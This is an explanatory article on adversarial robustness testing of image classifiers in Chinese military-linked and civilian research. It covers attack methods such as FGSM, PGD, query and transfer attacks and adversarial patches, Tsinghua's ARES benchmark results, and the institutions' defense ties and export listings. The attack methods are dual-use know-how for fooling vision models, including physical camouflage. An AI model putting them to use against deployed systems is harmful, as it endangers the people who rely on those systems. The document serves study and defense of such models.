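# Adversarial robustness testing in Chinese defense-linked AI research

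## What adversarial robustness is, and which Chinese research counts as defense-linked

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay correct when an opponent has altered its inputs to cause errors. Researchers test for it by altering a set of inputs themselves, within a fixed limit, and counting how often the model still answers correctly. The subject belongs to both computer security and machine learning, and it matters wherever a system acts on what a model recognizes, such as a phone that unlocks for a face or a drone that picks out a vehicle.

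In China, military academies, arms-industry institutes, civilian universities and private companies all publish work of this kind. Their documented ties to the armed forces range from direct command to none, and published tests seldom show whether the military will use the results.

### Inputs altered on purpose

An input altered to mislead a model is an adversarial example. Li, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification*, define it as follows. Let F be the model, x an original image and y its correct label. A changed image x′ is an adversarial example if

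F(x′) ≠ y and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote a measure of distance between the two images, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. In the review's example, a network labels a picture of a truck as an ostrich after a change too slight to see.

A budget is meaningful only if the tester specifies how to measure distance. *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) lists three common measures. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ budget of 0.01 lets every pixel change by up to 0.01. The sensible size depends on the images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) allowed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 for handwritten digits, because digits are nearly pure black and white and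 people can still read them after such a change. For a photograph, a change of only 0.007, about one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, was enough to change a large network's answer.

Attacks also differ in their aim and in what the attacker knows. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "bus" for a tank. A white-box attacker has the model's structure, parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has none of these. Xu and colleagues explain that a black-box attacker can either send the model many inputs and learn from its outputs, or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack transfers to the real target. Transfer is the more realistic threat in war, because an army will rarely possess its enemy's model or be free to query it thousands of times. White-box tests are still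 worth running because they come closer to the worst case.

Most laboratory attacks are digital, meaning that the attacker edits the image file and controls every pixel. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the object or the scene, and the change has to keep working despite the effects of the camera, viewing angle and light. Li and colleagues mention a patterned T-shirt from Northeastern University in the United States that hid its wearer from smart cameras. They also mention markings that Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed on a road, after which a Tesla Model S misread the lane line and drove into the oncoming lane. The mathematics is much the same for both kinds of attack, but a high score in a digital test is weak evidence of how a painted vehicle would fare at two kilometers in haze.

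### Why small changes add up

The simplest explanation of the phenomenon needs only a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the model has 1,000 inputs and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who can shift each input by 0.01 raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each shift adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the output. Together, the thousand shifts move the output by 1.0, enough to change any decision where it was less than 1.0 from the threshold.

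Goodfellow and colleagues state that, in general, with n inputs, an average weight size m and a budget ε, the attack moves the output by εmn. The L∞ budget stays the same however many inputs there are, but the change in the output grows with their number, and images have many pixels. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each of the thousand inputs is equally likely to move up or down, the expected change in the output is zero and the typical change is about 0.03, roughly a thirtieth of what the attacker achieves.

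Deep networks are not linear, but the same paper proposed that they behave linearly enough for the argument to carry over. From this its authors derived the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. It computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of the model's error) with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the error larger:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

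On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, one network got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

The attack's success is evidence for the linear account, but it is not conclusive. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. A typical network is linear within each of many small regions and bends at their borders, so the linear account implies that an image and its attacked version lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the network bent significantly more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

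Rival explanations attribute adversarial examples to the data or to the way a network stores what it has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but are invisible to people and can be reversed by a small change. On this view, the attacker exploits something true that the model has learned about its data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) objects that some adversarial examples do not use such features and look like defects in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that the cause is compression, because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap and changing one disturbs others. Models trained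 on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between models. The clearest evidence for this comes from synthetic settings in which the experimenters controlled the overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes a related argument and adds that the effect compounds from layer to layer.

The Chinese reviews treat the cause of adversarial examples as an open question. Xu and colleagues list four hypotheses and report no consensus. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning Models*, sort a longer list of causes and find no mature, unified theory. As a result, nobody can yet identify a model's weak points from its design. Testers have to attack it, and a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. Li and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology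 note that finding the smallest change that fools a given network is an NP-complete problem, which makes exact calculation infeasible for large networks.

### Training against an attacker

The best-known defense is adversarial training: attack the model while it learns, and teach it the right answers for the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form as a contest between two optimizers:

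min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, S for the set of changes the attacker may make, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner step searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. The paper used projected gradient descent for the inner step, which repeats the one-step attack in small moves and brings the image back within the allowed limit whenever a move exceeds it. The attack reached nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starting points, so the authors conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

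Their results show how much a robustness figure depends on the assumed attacker. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes, their best network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and more than 64% against transferred attacks. These 2017 figures don't show how well current defenses work, but the gap between them is a reason to check which attacker was assumed for any later score.

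Training on images with random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to recognize digits, and its error rate under attack was 89.4% before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. When they trained it on randomly perturbed images instead, the error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training, because the trainer must generate new attacks as the model changes. It also tends to lower clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right. *Robustness of deep neural networks in engineering systems* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that in some simple settings any model with perfect resistance to bounded attacks must get some clean inputs wrong. The protection also extends only to the set S. A model trained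 to withstand tiny changes to every pixel has not been trained to handle a large, visible patch of paint on one side of a truck.

### Noise, weather and faulty sensors

In Chinese technical writing, the word for robustness, 鲁棒性, often covers resistance to both deliberate attacks and ordinary disturbances, so a paper that reports "robustness" may have tested for either. Jin and colleagues define it that broadly, but distinguish crafted perturbations from extreme weather, electromagnetic interference, aging sensors and dropped camera frames. Li and colleagues reserve a narrower term, 对抗鲁棒性, for resistance to attack, and note that metrics based on blur, image compression or natural noise do not strictly measure it.

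A model can have either adversarial robustness or robustness to common perturbations without the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that networks can withstand random noise and remain open to attack, as the linear example suggests, since random shifts cancel out. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C, a widely used test of ordinary image corruption that deliberately excludes worst-case adversarial changes. They also found that a defense attackers had learned to bypass still helped considerably against common perturbations. Adversarial training does not automatically prepare a model for bad weather either. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested training methods on traffic signs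 in snow and rain, and those that used modelled weather consistently beat ordinary adversarial training.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) is a typical weather test of drone detectors. It reports that training on foggy images raised a detector's score in heavy fog from 0.022 to 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered its score in clear skies by 9.1%. Drone detection is plainly of military interest, but the test includes no opponent, so it doesn't show how well the detector would spot a drone painted to deceive it.

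Whether a disturbance counts as an adversarial attack depends on whether someone chose it to fool the model, not on its physical cause. Sunlight and headlights are ordinary conditions, but Jin and colleagues cite work in which light from particular directions made models misclassify traffic signs at a high rate. Such an error belongs with those caused by weather and noise unless someone searched for the angle that fools the model and then used it, which would be a physical attack. Similarly, electronic jamming is an adversarial attack if the jammer means to make the model choose the wrong label, but not if the aim is only to drown out the sensor.

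### Four degrees of defense link

Military institutions have the closest tie to defense. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the Army Engineering University and the Academy of Military Sciences are parts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so an affiliation with such an institution is enough to establish a paper's defense link. The academy leads and coordinates military science for the whole force, from doctrine to technical innovation, according to the *China Defence Universities Tracker*. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, publishes the tracker, which is a main public source on these ties.

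The next group is the institutes of the state arms industry. Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment* describes how the Chinese government reorganized the industry in 1999 into ten group companies, each with a network of subsidiaries and research institutes. Many of the institutes go by numbers, which makes them easy to overlook in a list of authors. JD Supra names the 771 and 772 institutes of the space group CASC among seven Chinese entities to which the United States restricted exports in one action, and Kharon adds the 58th institute of the electronics group CETC. These institutes are linked to defense through their parent companies, which make equipment for the military. The parent companies may also make civilian goods, so ownership alone doesn't show that a given paper has a military purpose.

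Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University belong to the Seven Sons of National Defence and have served the arms industry for decades, though they are not military units. ASPI rates Harbin Institute of Technology "very high" risk and records that it holds top-secret credentials. According to ASPI's *Major Expansion*, the rating reflects how close an institution is to the military and security apparatus, based on public data. It covers the whole university, including departments that have nothing to do with weapons.

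The largest and most loosely linked group is civilian universities and firms with some defense work. The Strategist's *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities* reports that more than 150 universities have clearance for classified research, and that the defense industry agency has supervised at least 61 universities outside the Seven Sons. Times Higher Education traces the supervision to 101 "joint construction" agreements signed since 1999. These counts are some years old. Since then, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, dozens of leading universities have deepened their research partnerships with state arms manufacturers.

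Tsinghua University belongs here, and it does substantial defense work. The Strategist, ASPI's own publication, reports that Tsinghua has at least eight defense laboratories, including one that works on air-to-air missiles. It also reports that in 2013 China's nuclear weapons program sponsored 40 Tsinghua doctoral students, who had to work for the program after graduating. None of this ties a particular Tsinghua computer-vision group to the military. For firms, the best evidence is often commercial. Kharon quotes a disclosure in which Zhuhai Orbita, a listed satellite company, told investors that the target customers for its satellite data included the military. This shows that the company wanted to sell to the military, but a contract would be stronger evidence.

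### What affiliations, grants and export lists prove

An affiliation shows where an author works, not whether a commander asked for the research or anyone has put the result into a weapon. A laboratory's name can also make it sound more or less military than it is. Li, Jiang and colleagues include authors from a Wuhan University laboratory for "aerospace information security", which sounds military but belongs to the Ministry of Education, and the grants they acknowledge come from civilian national programs. The title "defense science and technology key laboratory" is better evidence of a military link. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) keeps a database of these laboratories and their supervising bodies, which lists the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission as the supervisor of one that studies army weapons systems.

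A grant number shows who funded the work, and sometimes under which program, but it doesn't rule out other users. The NUDT review by Li and colleagues acknowledges only the National Natural Science Foundation and a Hunan provincial program, so a search for military funding would miss it even though it was written entirely inside a military university. It would also be a mistake to call the review by Jin and colleagues defense research just because one author works at Harbin Institute of Technology. The text lists national defense among the fields that fragile models endanger, but that author's department is civil engineering, the funding is civilian, and the applications it examines are factories, power grids and self-driving cars.

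Export controls are another kind of evidence that an institution is defense-linked. The main American one is the Entity List, which restricts exports to the parties on it. The US Commerce Department lists parties that it reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A listing is therefore a judgment about an institution, not about any one paper, and it can be based on future risk.

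NUDT has been on the list since 2015, under terms revised in 2019. The copy of the list on the University of Georgia's *Export Control* page shows that the rule covers all items subject to the export regulations, with a presumption that the government will refuse a license. Base's *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)*, a commercial compilation, still showed the university on the list on April 29, 2026. The list also includes institutions outside the military. Sichuan University appears in the Georgia copy, with case-by-case review of licenses, and FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, notes the addition of the National Time Service Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

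The public record on universities with defense missions needs more careful reading. *Revisions to the Entity List*, an older rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), tightened the terms for Northwestern Polytechnical University. This shows that the university was on the list then, but not that it is there today. Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology appear on a list of high-risk institutions that the University of Central Florida (UCF, 2023) drew up for its own staff. According to a footnote, only some of the listed institutions are also "denied entities", so inclusion does not establish that US export controls single out either university.

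## Tsinghua's ARES benchmark for image models

In 2020, researchers from Tsinghua University's computer science department and the company RealAI published a benchmark of adversarial robustness, a fixed collection of attacks, models and scoring rules for comparing defenses. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) criticized the usual practice of testing a new defense against a handful of attacks and reporting its accuracy at one perturbation budget. New attacks soon broke many of the defenses that had passed such tests. The lead author, Dong Yinpeng, was a doctoral student of Zhu Jun, one of the paper's two corresponding authors. The benchmark's code is now called ARES, for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety.

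### The attackers and the defenses

Any such test needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The benchmark includes both untargeted and targeted attacks and limits their changes by either the L∞ or the L2 measure. It gives the attacker one of four levels of knowledge:

| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker works with | Attacks in the benchmark |
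|---|---|---|
| White-box | Structure, parameters and gradients | FGSM, BIM, MIM, DeepFool, C&W |
| Transfer | A substitute model | FGSM, BIM, MIM, DIM |
| Score-based | The probabilities the target returns | ZOO, NES, SPSA, NATTACK |
| Decision-based | Only the class the target picks | Boundary, Evolutionary |

The paper's total of 15 attacks counts three twice, so there are 12 distinct algorithms. FGSM is the one-step fast gradient sign method, and BIM repeats it in many small steps. MIM, which Dong had proposed earlier, adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of previous steps and the attack is less likely to get stuck. DeepFool and C&W search for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it.

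Score-based attackers have no access to the model's gradients. NES and SPSA estimate them by making small random changes to the image and measuring how the model's output probabilities change, while NATTACK learns which region around the image is likely to contain a successful change. These attacks may query the target up to 20,000 times per image. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted class, so the Boundary attack uses a random walk along the border between two classes.

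The benchmark tests 16 models, eight for each of two image sets. The group used all 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two of the models are undefended networks that serve as a baseline. Defenses in the others include adversarial training, transformations that clean up the image before the model receives it, random changes to the image or the network, and groups of networks that vote. A few models have certified defenses, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed.

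### Two curves in place of one number

Dong and colleagues calculate robust accuracy over all the test images, including those the model got wrong before any attack. They calculate the success rate of untargeted attacks over only the images the model first got right, and that of targeted attacks over the whole test set. Suppose a model recognizes 80 of 100 images and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 40 of those. Its robust accuracy is 40%, but the attack success rate is 50%, so the two figures don't add up to 100%.

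The benchmark's first curve plots accuracy against the perturbation budget. An invented example shows why that is worth the trouble. Two models face the same ten images, and for each image the tester finds the smallest change, in brightness steps out of 255, that makes the model fail. Model A starts with nine images right, and they fail at 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9 and 10 steps. Model B starts with eight right, and they fail at 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 14 steps. Their accuracy then falls as follows:

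| Budget (brightness steps) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 20% | 40% |
| 12 | 0% | 10% |

Model A would rank as more robust in a paper that tested at 4 steps, and B would in one that tested at 8. Another common measure, the median smallest change over all ten images, favors A by 6 steps to 5 if images that the model misclassified from the start count as zero. All of these figures are correct. A is the better choice against an opponent who can make only slight changes, and B is better against one who can make larger changes.

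Drawing the curve is easy for attacks that look for the smallest change, since the tester only has to count how many changes fall within each budget. The preprint *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also explains that, for attacks with a budget fixed in advance, the group ran a binary search for each image, raising or lowering the budget until it found the smallest one at which the attack worked. The search assumes that an attack that works at one budget will also work at a larger one.

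The second curve keeps the perturbation budget fixed and plots accuracy against attack strength, measured as the number of steps or queries the attack uses. Two models may both fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 steps and the other after 100. The model that takes 100 steps is harder to attack, which matters if the attacker has little time or if the target's owner would notice a large number of queries.

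### What the tests found

The table gives part of the CIFAR-10 results for untargeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or eight brightness steps. PGD-AT is the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and TRADES is a variant of it. JPEG compresses each image before the network receives it. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions, and ADP trains several networks together so that they assign different probabilities to the incorrect classes.

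| Model | Clean | FGSM, white-box | BIM, white-box | BIM, transfer | NES, score-based | NATTACK, score-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| JPEG | 80.9% | 31.2% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
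| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 71.4% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

Adversarial training gave the best protection against white-box attacks on both image sets. Models trained against L∞ changes also resisted L2 changes, which they had not been trained against. The table can't isolate how much adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images, because the models also differ in size and design. Dong's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021), offers a more direct comparison, in which the same type of network scored 94.81% on clean images after ordinary training and 86.91% after adversarial training.

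The swap in the invented example also happened in the real tests. Under white-box attack, TRADES did better than PGD-AT at a budget of 0.05, about 13 brightness steps, and worse at 0.15, about 38 steps. The larger budget is nearly five times the usual 8/255 for these images, so the result gives little reason to doubt the ranking at 8/255, though it would matter to someone who expects large changes to the images.

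Rankings also depended on the attacker's knowledge. RSE kept only 23.5% accuracy against white-box BIM but 79.7% against NES, the highest of any model. NES estimates the gradient from small changes in the target's output, which RSE's random noise obscures. Dong and colleagues found the same on ImageNet, where two randomized defenses did better than the others under most query attacks. They suggested designing query attacks that can handle random outputs. NATTACK already cut RSE's accuracy to 48.6%, far lower than NES did.

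The transfer results need the most careful reading because they depend on the substitute model used to build the attacks. The group used TRADES as the substitute for every CIFAR-10 model except TRADES itself, since attacks built on weaker models seldom transferred to the two strongest ones. Under this setup, the undefended network did as well as PGD-AT, at 70.3% against 70.2%. In Dong's thesis, attacks built on an ordinary network left an adversarially trained one at 85.35%, close to its clean accuracy of 86.91%. An attacker who guessed wrong about how the target was trained might therefore do it almost no harm.

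Image size may also affect transfer. MIM and DIM, both designed to transfer better than BIM, did so on ImageNet but not on the smaller CIFAR-10 images. The group tentatively suggests that BIM fits its changes too closely to the substitute model on ImageNet because there are so many pixels to adjust.

### Defenses that only look strong

ADP and PGD-AT both score 56.0% against FGSM. With FGSM alone, they would have seemed equally robust, and ADP would have seemed the better choice because of its higher clean accuracy. Against BIM, which takes more steps, PGD-AT scores 48.3% and ADP scores 12.2%. The Tsinghua group developed ADP and deserves credit for including its weak result in the table.

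The central difficulty of all such testing is that a robust accuracy figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. Plotting accuracy across a range of budgets doesn't solve this, since a weak attack overstates robustness at every budget.

Some defenses defeat standard attacks by spoiling the gradient that the attack follows. JPEG compression rounds values off, for example, so a tiny change to a pixel often changes nothing in the output and the attack gets no hint of which way to go. The network itself may be as fragile as before. An adaptive attack is one designed with the particular defense in mind. ARES uses two well-known techniques for this:

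- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defense when it computes the model's answer, but replaces the defense with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.
- Expectation over transformation (EoT) deals with random defenses by averaging the gradient over many random draws, so that the noise cancels out.

Dong and colleagues included defenses that others had already broken in this way because they wanted to see how those defenses behaved under the full range of attackers. The finding about randomization came from that choice.

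BPDA and EoT are general tools, though, and ARES applied every attack with the same settings to every model. The group left the effect of those settings for later work. An opponent would tune the attack to each target, which would probably have been more effective, judging by the benchmark's results. NATTACK, which doesn't use the model's internals, cut ADP's accuracy to 2.4%, while white-box BIM left it at 12.2%. JPEG shows a smaller gap of the same kind. Since a white-box attacker can also run NATTACK, 12.2% can't be ADP's worst case. The wide choice of attacks exposed that the white-box tests were too weak for this defense.

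A stricter way of counting is to credit the model with an image only if it withstands every attack in the set. Dong uses this in his thesis, in a chapter on a new training method. Three of the models, all of the same type of network, show how much difference it makes:

| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 50.03% | 48.26% |
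| Feature scattering | 70.85% | 37.40% |

PGD here is the multi-step attack of Mądry and colleagues. A model trained with the one-step FGSM attack kept 79.86% accuracy against FGSM but almost none against stronger attacks. Feature scattering, another form of adversarial training, seemed to beat the standard method by 20 points under PGD. Against the full set of attacks, it trailed the standard method by 11 points, mostly because one attack on the network's internal features left it with 37.45% accuracy. Without that attack, the thesis would have ranked feature scattering first.

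The usual remedy is now a standard set of strong attacks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) maintain a public ranking based on AutoAttack, which combines white-box and black-box attacks and needs no manual tuning. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, because people may design defenses that resist AutoAttack but little else. The Tsinghua group adopted AutoAttack for the white-box tests in its later benchmark, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), but kept the robustness curves.

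Stronger attacks barely lower the measured accuracy of models with sound adversarial training. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) tested one such CIFAR-10 model, which kept 66.75% accuracy under PGD, 65.88% under AutoAttack and 65.78% under the paper's own attack, which adapts to the model. Large errors in robustness estimates are more likely when a defense is unusual and nobody has yet tried hard to break it, so there is reason for caution about any robustness claim that rests on a novel method and its inventors' own tests.

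### Contests for outside attackers

Offering prizes is another way to find stronger attacks. In 2021 Tsinghua and the technology company Alibaba launched a contest in white-box attacks on defended models, which the adaptive AutoAttack team entered. They also ran a companion contest, which Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) describe in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*. It had no perturbation budget, so entrants could change an image as much as they liked, provided that people still recognized what it showed.

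The organizers chose 15 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all of which the target models classified correctly, and divided them among three stages. In the first two stages, a computer scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by one measure of how natural the altered images looked and another of how close they were to the originals. After the first stage, the organizers replaced the three target models with larger ones, which penalized attacks that worked only on particular networks. In the final stage, five people compared each altered image with the original, voted on whether its meaning had changed and graded its quality.

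About a hundred teams submitted 3,007 entries. The winners, from Peking University and the University of Waterloo in Canada, tried seven budgets from 4 to 64 brightness steps and stopped at the smallest that also fooled models of their own that they had set aside as a check. Each image therefore changed only as much as transfer seemed to require. The runners-up had the lowest success rate of the top five in both early stages, but the judges rated their images highly. They had hidden their changes in fine detail, to which the eye is less sensitive. Yang Xiao, a co-author of the 2020 benchmark, was on that team.

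A contest without a limit on pixel changes is closer to the military problem in one respect, since someone painting a vehicle doesn't have to keep each pixel within eight brightness steps of its original value. But the contest was still digital. In his thesis, Dong acknowledges the same limitation in his own work and notes that published physical attacks often fail when conditions change.

### From RealSafe to ARES 2.0

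Dong and colleagues called the code library RealSafe in their 2020 paper and conference slides, but it had been renamed ARES by the time of Dong's thesis in December 2021. RealAI also sells a commercial product called RealSafe, so a mention of "RealSafe" from these years may refer to either that product or Tsinghua's public code library for researchers.

The slides list 11 supported attacks, but the description that accompanies *ARES*, which the group shares under the account name thu-ml, lists all 15 attacks and 16 defenses. It also gives a command that finds the smallest change that fools a chosen model, so a user can test a new model without writing an attack from scratch.

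thu-ml's *ARES 2.0* goes beyond classification. It can attack object detectors, which must find each object in a scene as well as name it, and it includes tools for adversarial training along with models that have already been through it. Detection is nearer to what a drone or a surveillance camera does, because a real scene doesn't arrive neatly cropped around one vehicle. However, the description still refers users to the 2020 paper, which tested only classifiers. Its accuracy figures therefore don't apply to the detectors in the new version.

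### A camera that takes another look

The group's more recent work tries to escape the contest over single images. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, present REIN-EAD, a defense for cameras that can move. It targets adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene. Because the attacker doesn't know where the camera will be, the attack looks for the patch p that causes the largest average error over many camera positions s:

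max over p of E over s [ L(f(A(p, o; s)), y) ]

Here o is the image from position s, A places the patch in that image as it would appear from there, f is the model, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. A patch that works well on average may still fail from some angles, and it may not fit the object it sits on when seen from the side. Most defenses get only one image, so they can't use these weaknesses.

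REIN-EAD has two parts. A perception model combines the current view with information kept from earlier views to make a prediction, and a policy model then chooses where to move the camera next. The first version, in *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), chose the single move expected to reduce the perception model's uncertainty most. Yang and colleagues found that this rule often sent the camera back to places it had already been. Their new version learns by trial and error to plan several moves ahead, with a reward at each step for lower uncertainty and fewer mistakes. It trains on a prepared collection of patches from different attack methods, which avoids creating new ones throughout training.

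Yang and colleagues report a 95% reduction in attack success rate across object classification, face recognition and detection for self-driving cars. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that used to succeed 80 times in 100 would now succeed about four times. They also report that the defense held up against unseen and adaptive attacks. The adaptive result deserves the most scrutiny, because an attacker trying to break REIN-EAD has to fool the model across a series of views and also predict or steer the camera's path. Such an attack is hard to build, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an ordinary classifier. The method also needs a camera that can move and time to move it, and according to the 2024 paper, it may require extra hardware or computation.

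### No military funder, one military team

The documents behind ARES show no direct link to defense. The 2020 paper, by researchers at Tsinghua and RealAI, acknowledges research support from the National Key Research and Development Program, the National Natural Science Foundation, a Beijing city fund, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two institutes. It also thanks several companies, including Huawei, JP Morgan and the American chipmaker NVIDIA. The library's acknowledgment lists only civilian sources, and Dong's thesis mentions support from Microsoft Research Asia, Baidu and ByteDance. REIN-EAD is by researchers at Tsinghua, some of whom work through a joint center with the German company Bosch.

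The paper's list of funders may be incomplete. Two of the science foundation grants have numbers beginning with U, which marks joint funds that a second organization contributes to, and the paper doesn't name that organization. The omission isn't evidence of military funding.

The only military affiliation appears in the contest paper, where the fifth-placed team is from the PLA's Army Engineering University. The team's seven members are co-authors, as are the other leading teams and the Tsinghua and Alibaba organizers. Beijing Institute of Technology and Beihang, both among the Seven Sons, supplied members of the third- and fourth-placed teams.

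The army team built its attack using eight substitute models and ran it for 100 steps, with changes limited to 16 brightness levels. The attack combined two methods that Dong had developed and published, momentum and a method that makes an attack less sensitive to shifts in the image, and added rotations of up to 30 degrees. The team reported a success rate of 78.38% in the final. Military researchers were therefore using the Tsinghua group's published methods by 2021, which they could have done without any contact with the group. The paper gives no sign that the army team helped to build ARES or that the military has adopted it.

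## How the National University of Defense Technology sorts the measures of robustness

The Tsinghua group compared models by attacking them repeatedly. In 2022, Li Zituo, Sun Jianbin, Yang Kewei and Xiong Dehui of NUDT's College of Systems Engineering in Changsha reviewed the measures researchers use to quantify the results of such attacks. They collected 35 indicators and sorted them by what they measure, but ran no experiments.

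Li and Yang's other interests help to explain the project. In their author profiles, both list test and evaluation (试验鉴定), the official Chinese process of testing equipment and deciding whether the armed forces may accept it. Yang also lists defense acquisition. The review covers only image classification and takes its examples from finance, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways to evaluate models. Evaluators can rank them by repeatedly testing attacks against defenses, or give each model a set of scores. Li and colleagues prefer scores, which they consider objective and quantifiable, and which may help a designer understand what to fix. In practice the two methods overlap. Most of the indicators used for scoring require adversarial examples, so a stronger attack changes a model's score as well as its rank, and the indicators include the robustness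 curves from Tsinghua's benchmark.

### The smallest change that fools a model

The key quantity for Li and colleagues is the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. The larger this change, the more robust the model is on that image.

For a linear model, a formula gives the exact answer. If the output is w · x + b and the decision flips at zero, the smallest change under the L∞ measure is

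|w · x + b| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and an output of 1.0, this comes to 1.0 / 100, or 0.01 per input.

Deep networks have no such formula. In a common design, each neuron is off, outputting zero, until its input passes a threshold, and then its output rises in proportion to the input. To find the exact smallest change, a program has to work out which neurons are on and which are off, and n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Fifty neurons allow more than 10¹⁵, and an image classifier has far more than fifty. The problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case of such a problem quickly.

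Researchers therefore try to find upper and lower bounds on the smallest change that fools the model. An attack gives an upper bound. If it fools the model with a change of five brightness steps, the smallest such change can't be more than five. A mathematical proof gives a lower bound. If it shows that no change of up to two steps fools the model, the smallest must be more than two. A better attack or proof might narrow the gap.

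The gap matters because a security guarantee requires a lower bound, while attacks provide only an upper one, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), from another military university, the Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou, share this concern. In *Rethinking Classifier and Adversarial Attack*, they argue that existing tests always overestimate the robustness of defended models because the tests don't get close enough to the true minimum.

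### Model behavior and the choice of denominator

One group of indicators uses only the model's outputs. The most familiar is robust accuracy, which Li and colleagues define as

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ count(F(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ)

Here x′ᵢ is the attacked version of image i, yᵢ is its correct label, and "count" is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if wrong. N is the number of images in the whole test set. A companion indicator, which they call attack accuracy, is the number of wrong answers divided by N.

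Tsinghua's benchmark uses a different denominator for its success rate in untargeted attacks, the number of images that the model first got right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right when they are clean and 45 right under attack, and the attack doesn't accidentally correct any of the original ten errors:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90 / 100 | 90% |
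| Robust accuracy, all images | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Share of initially correct images that stay correct | 45 / 90 | 50% |
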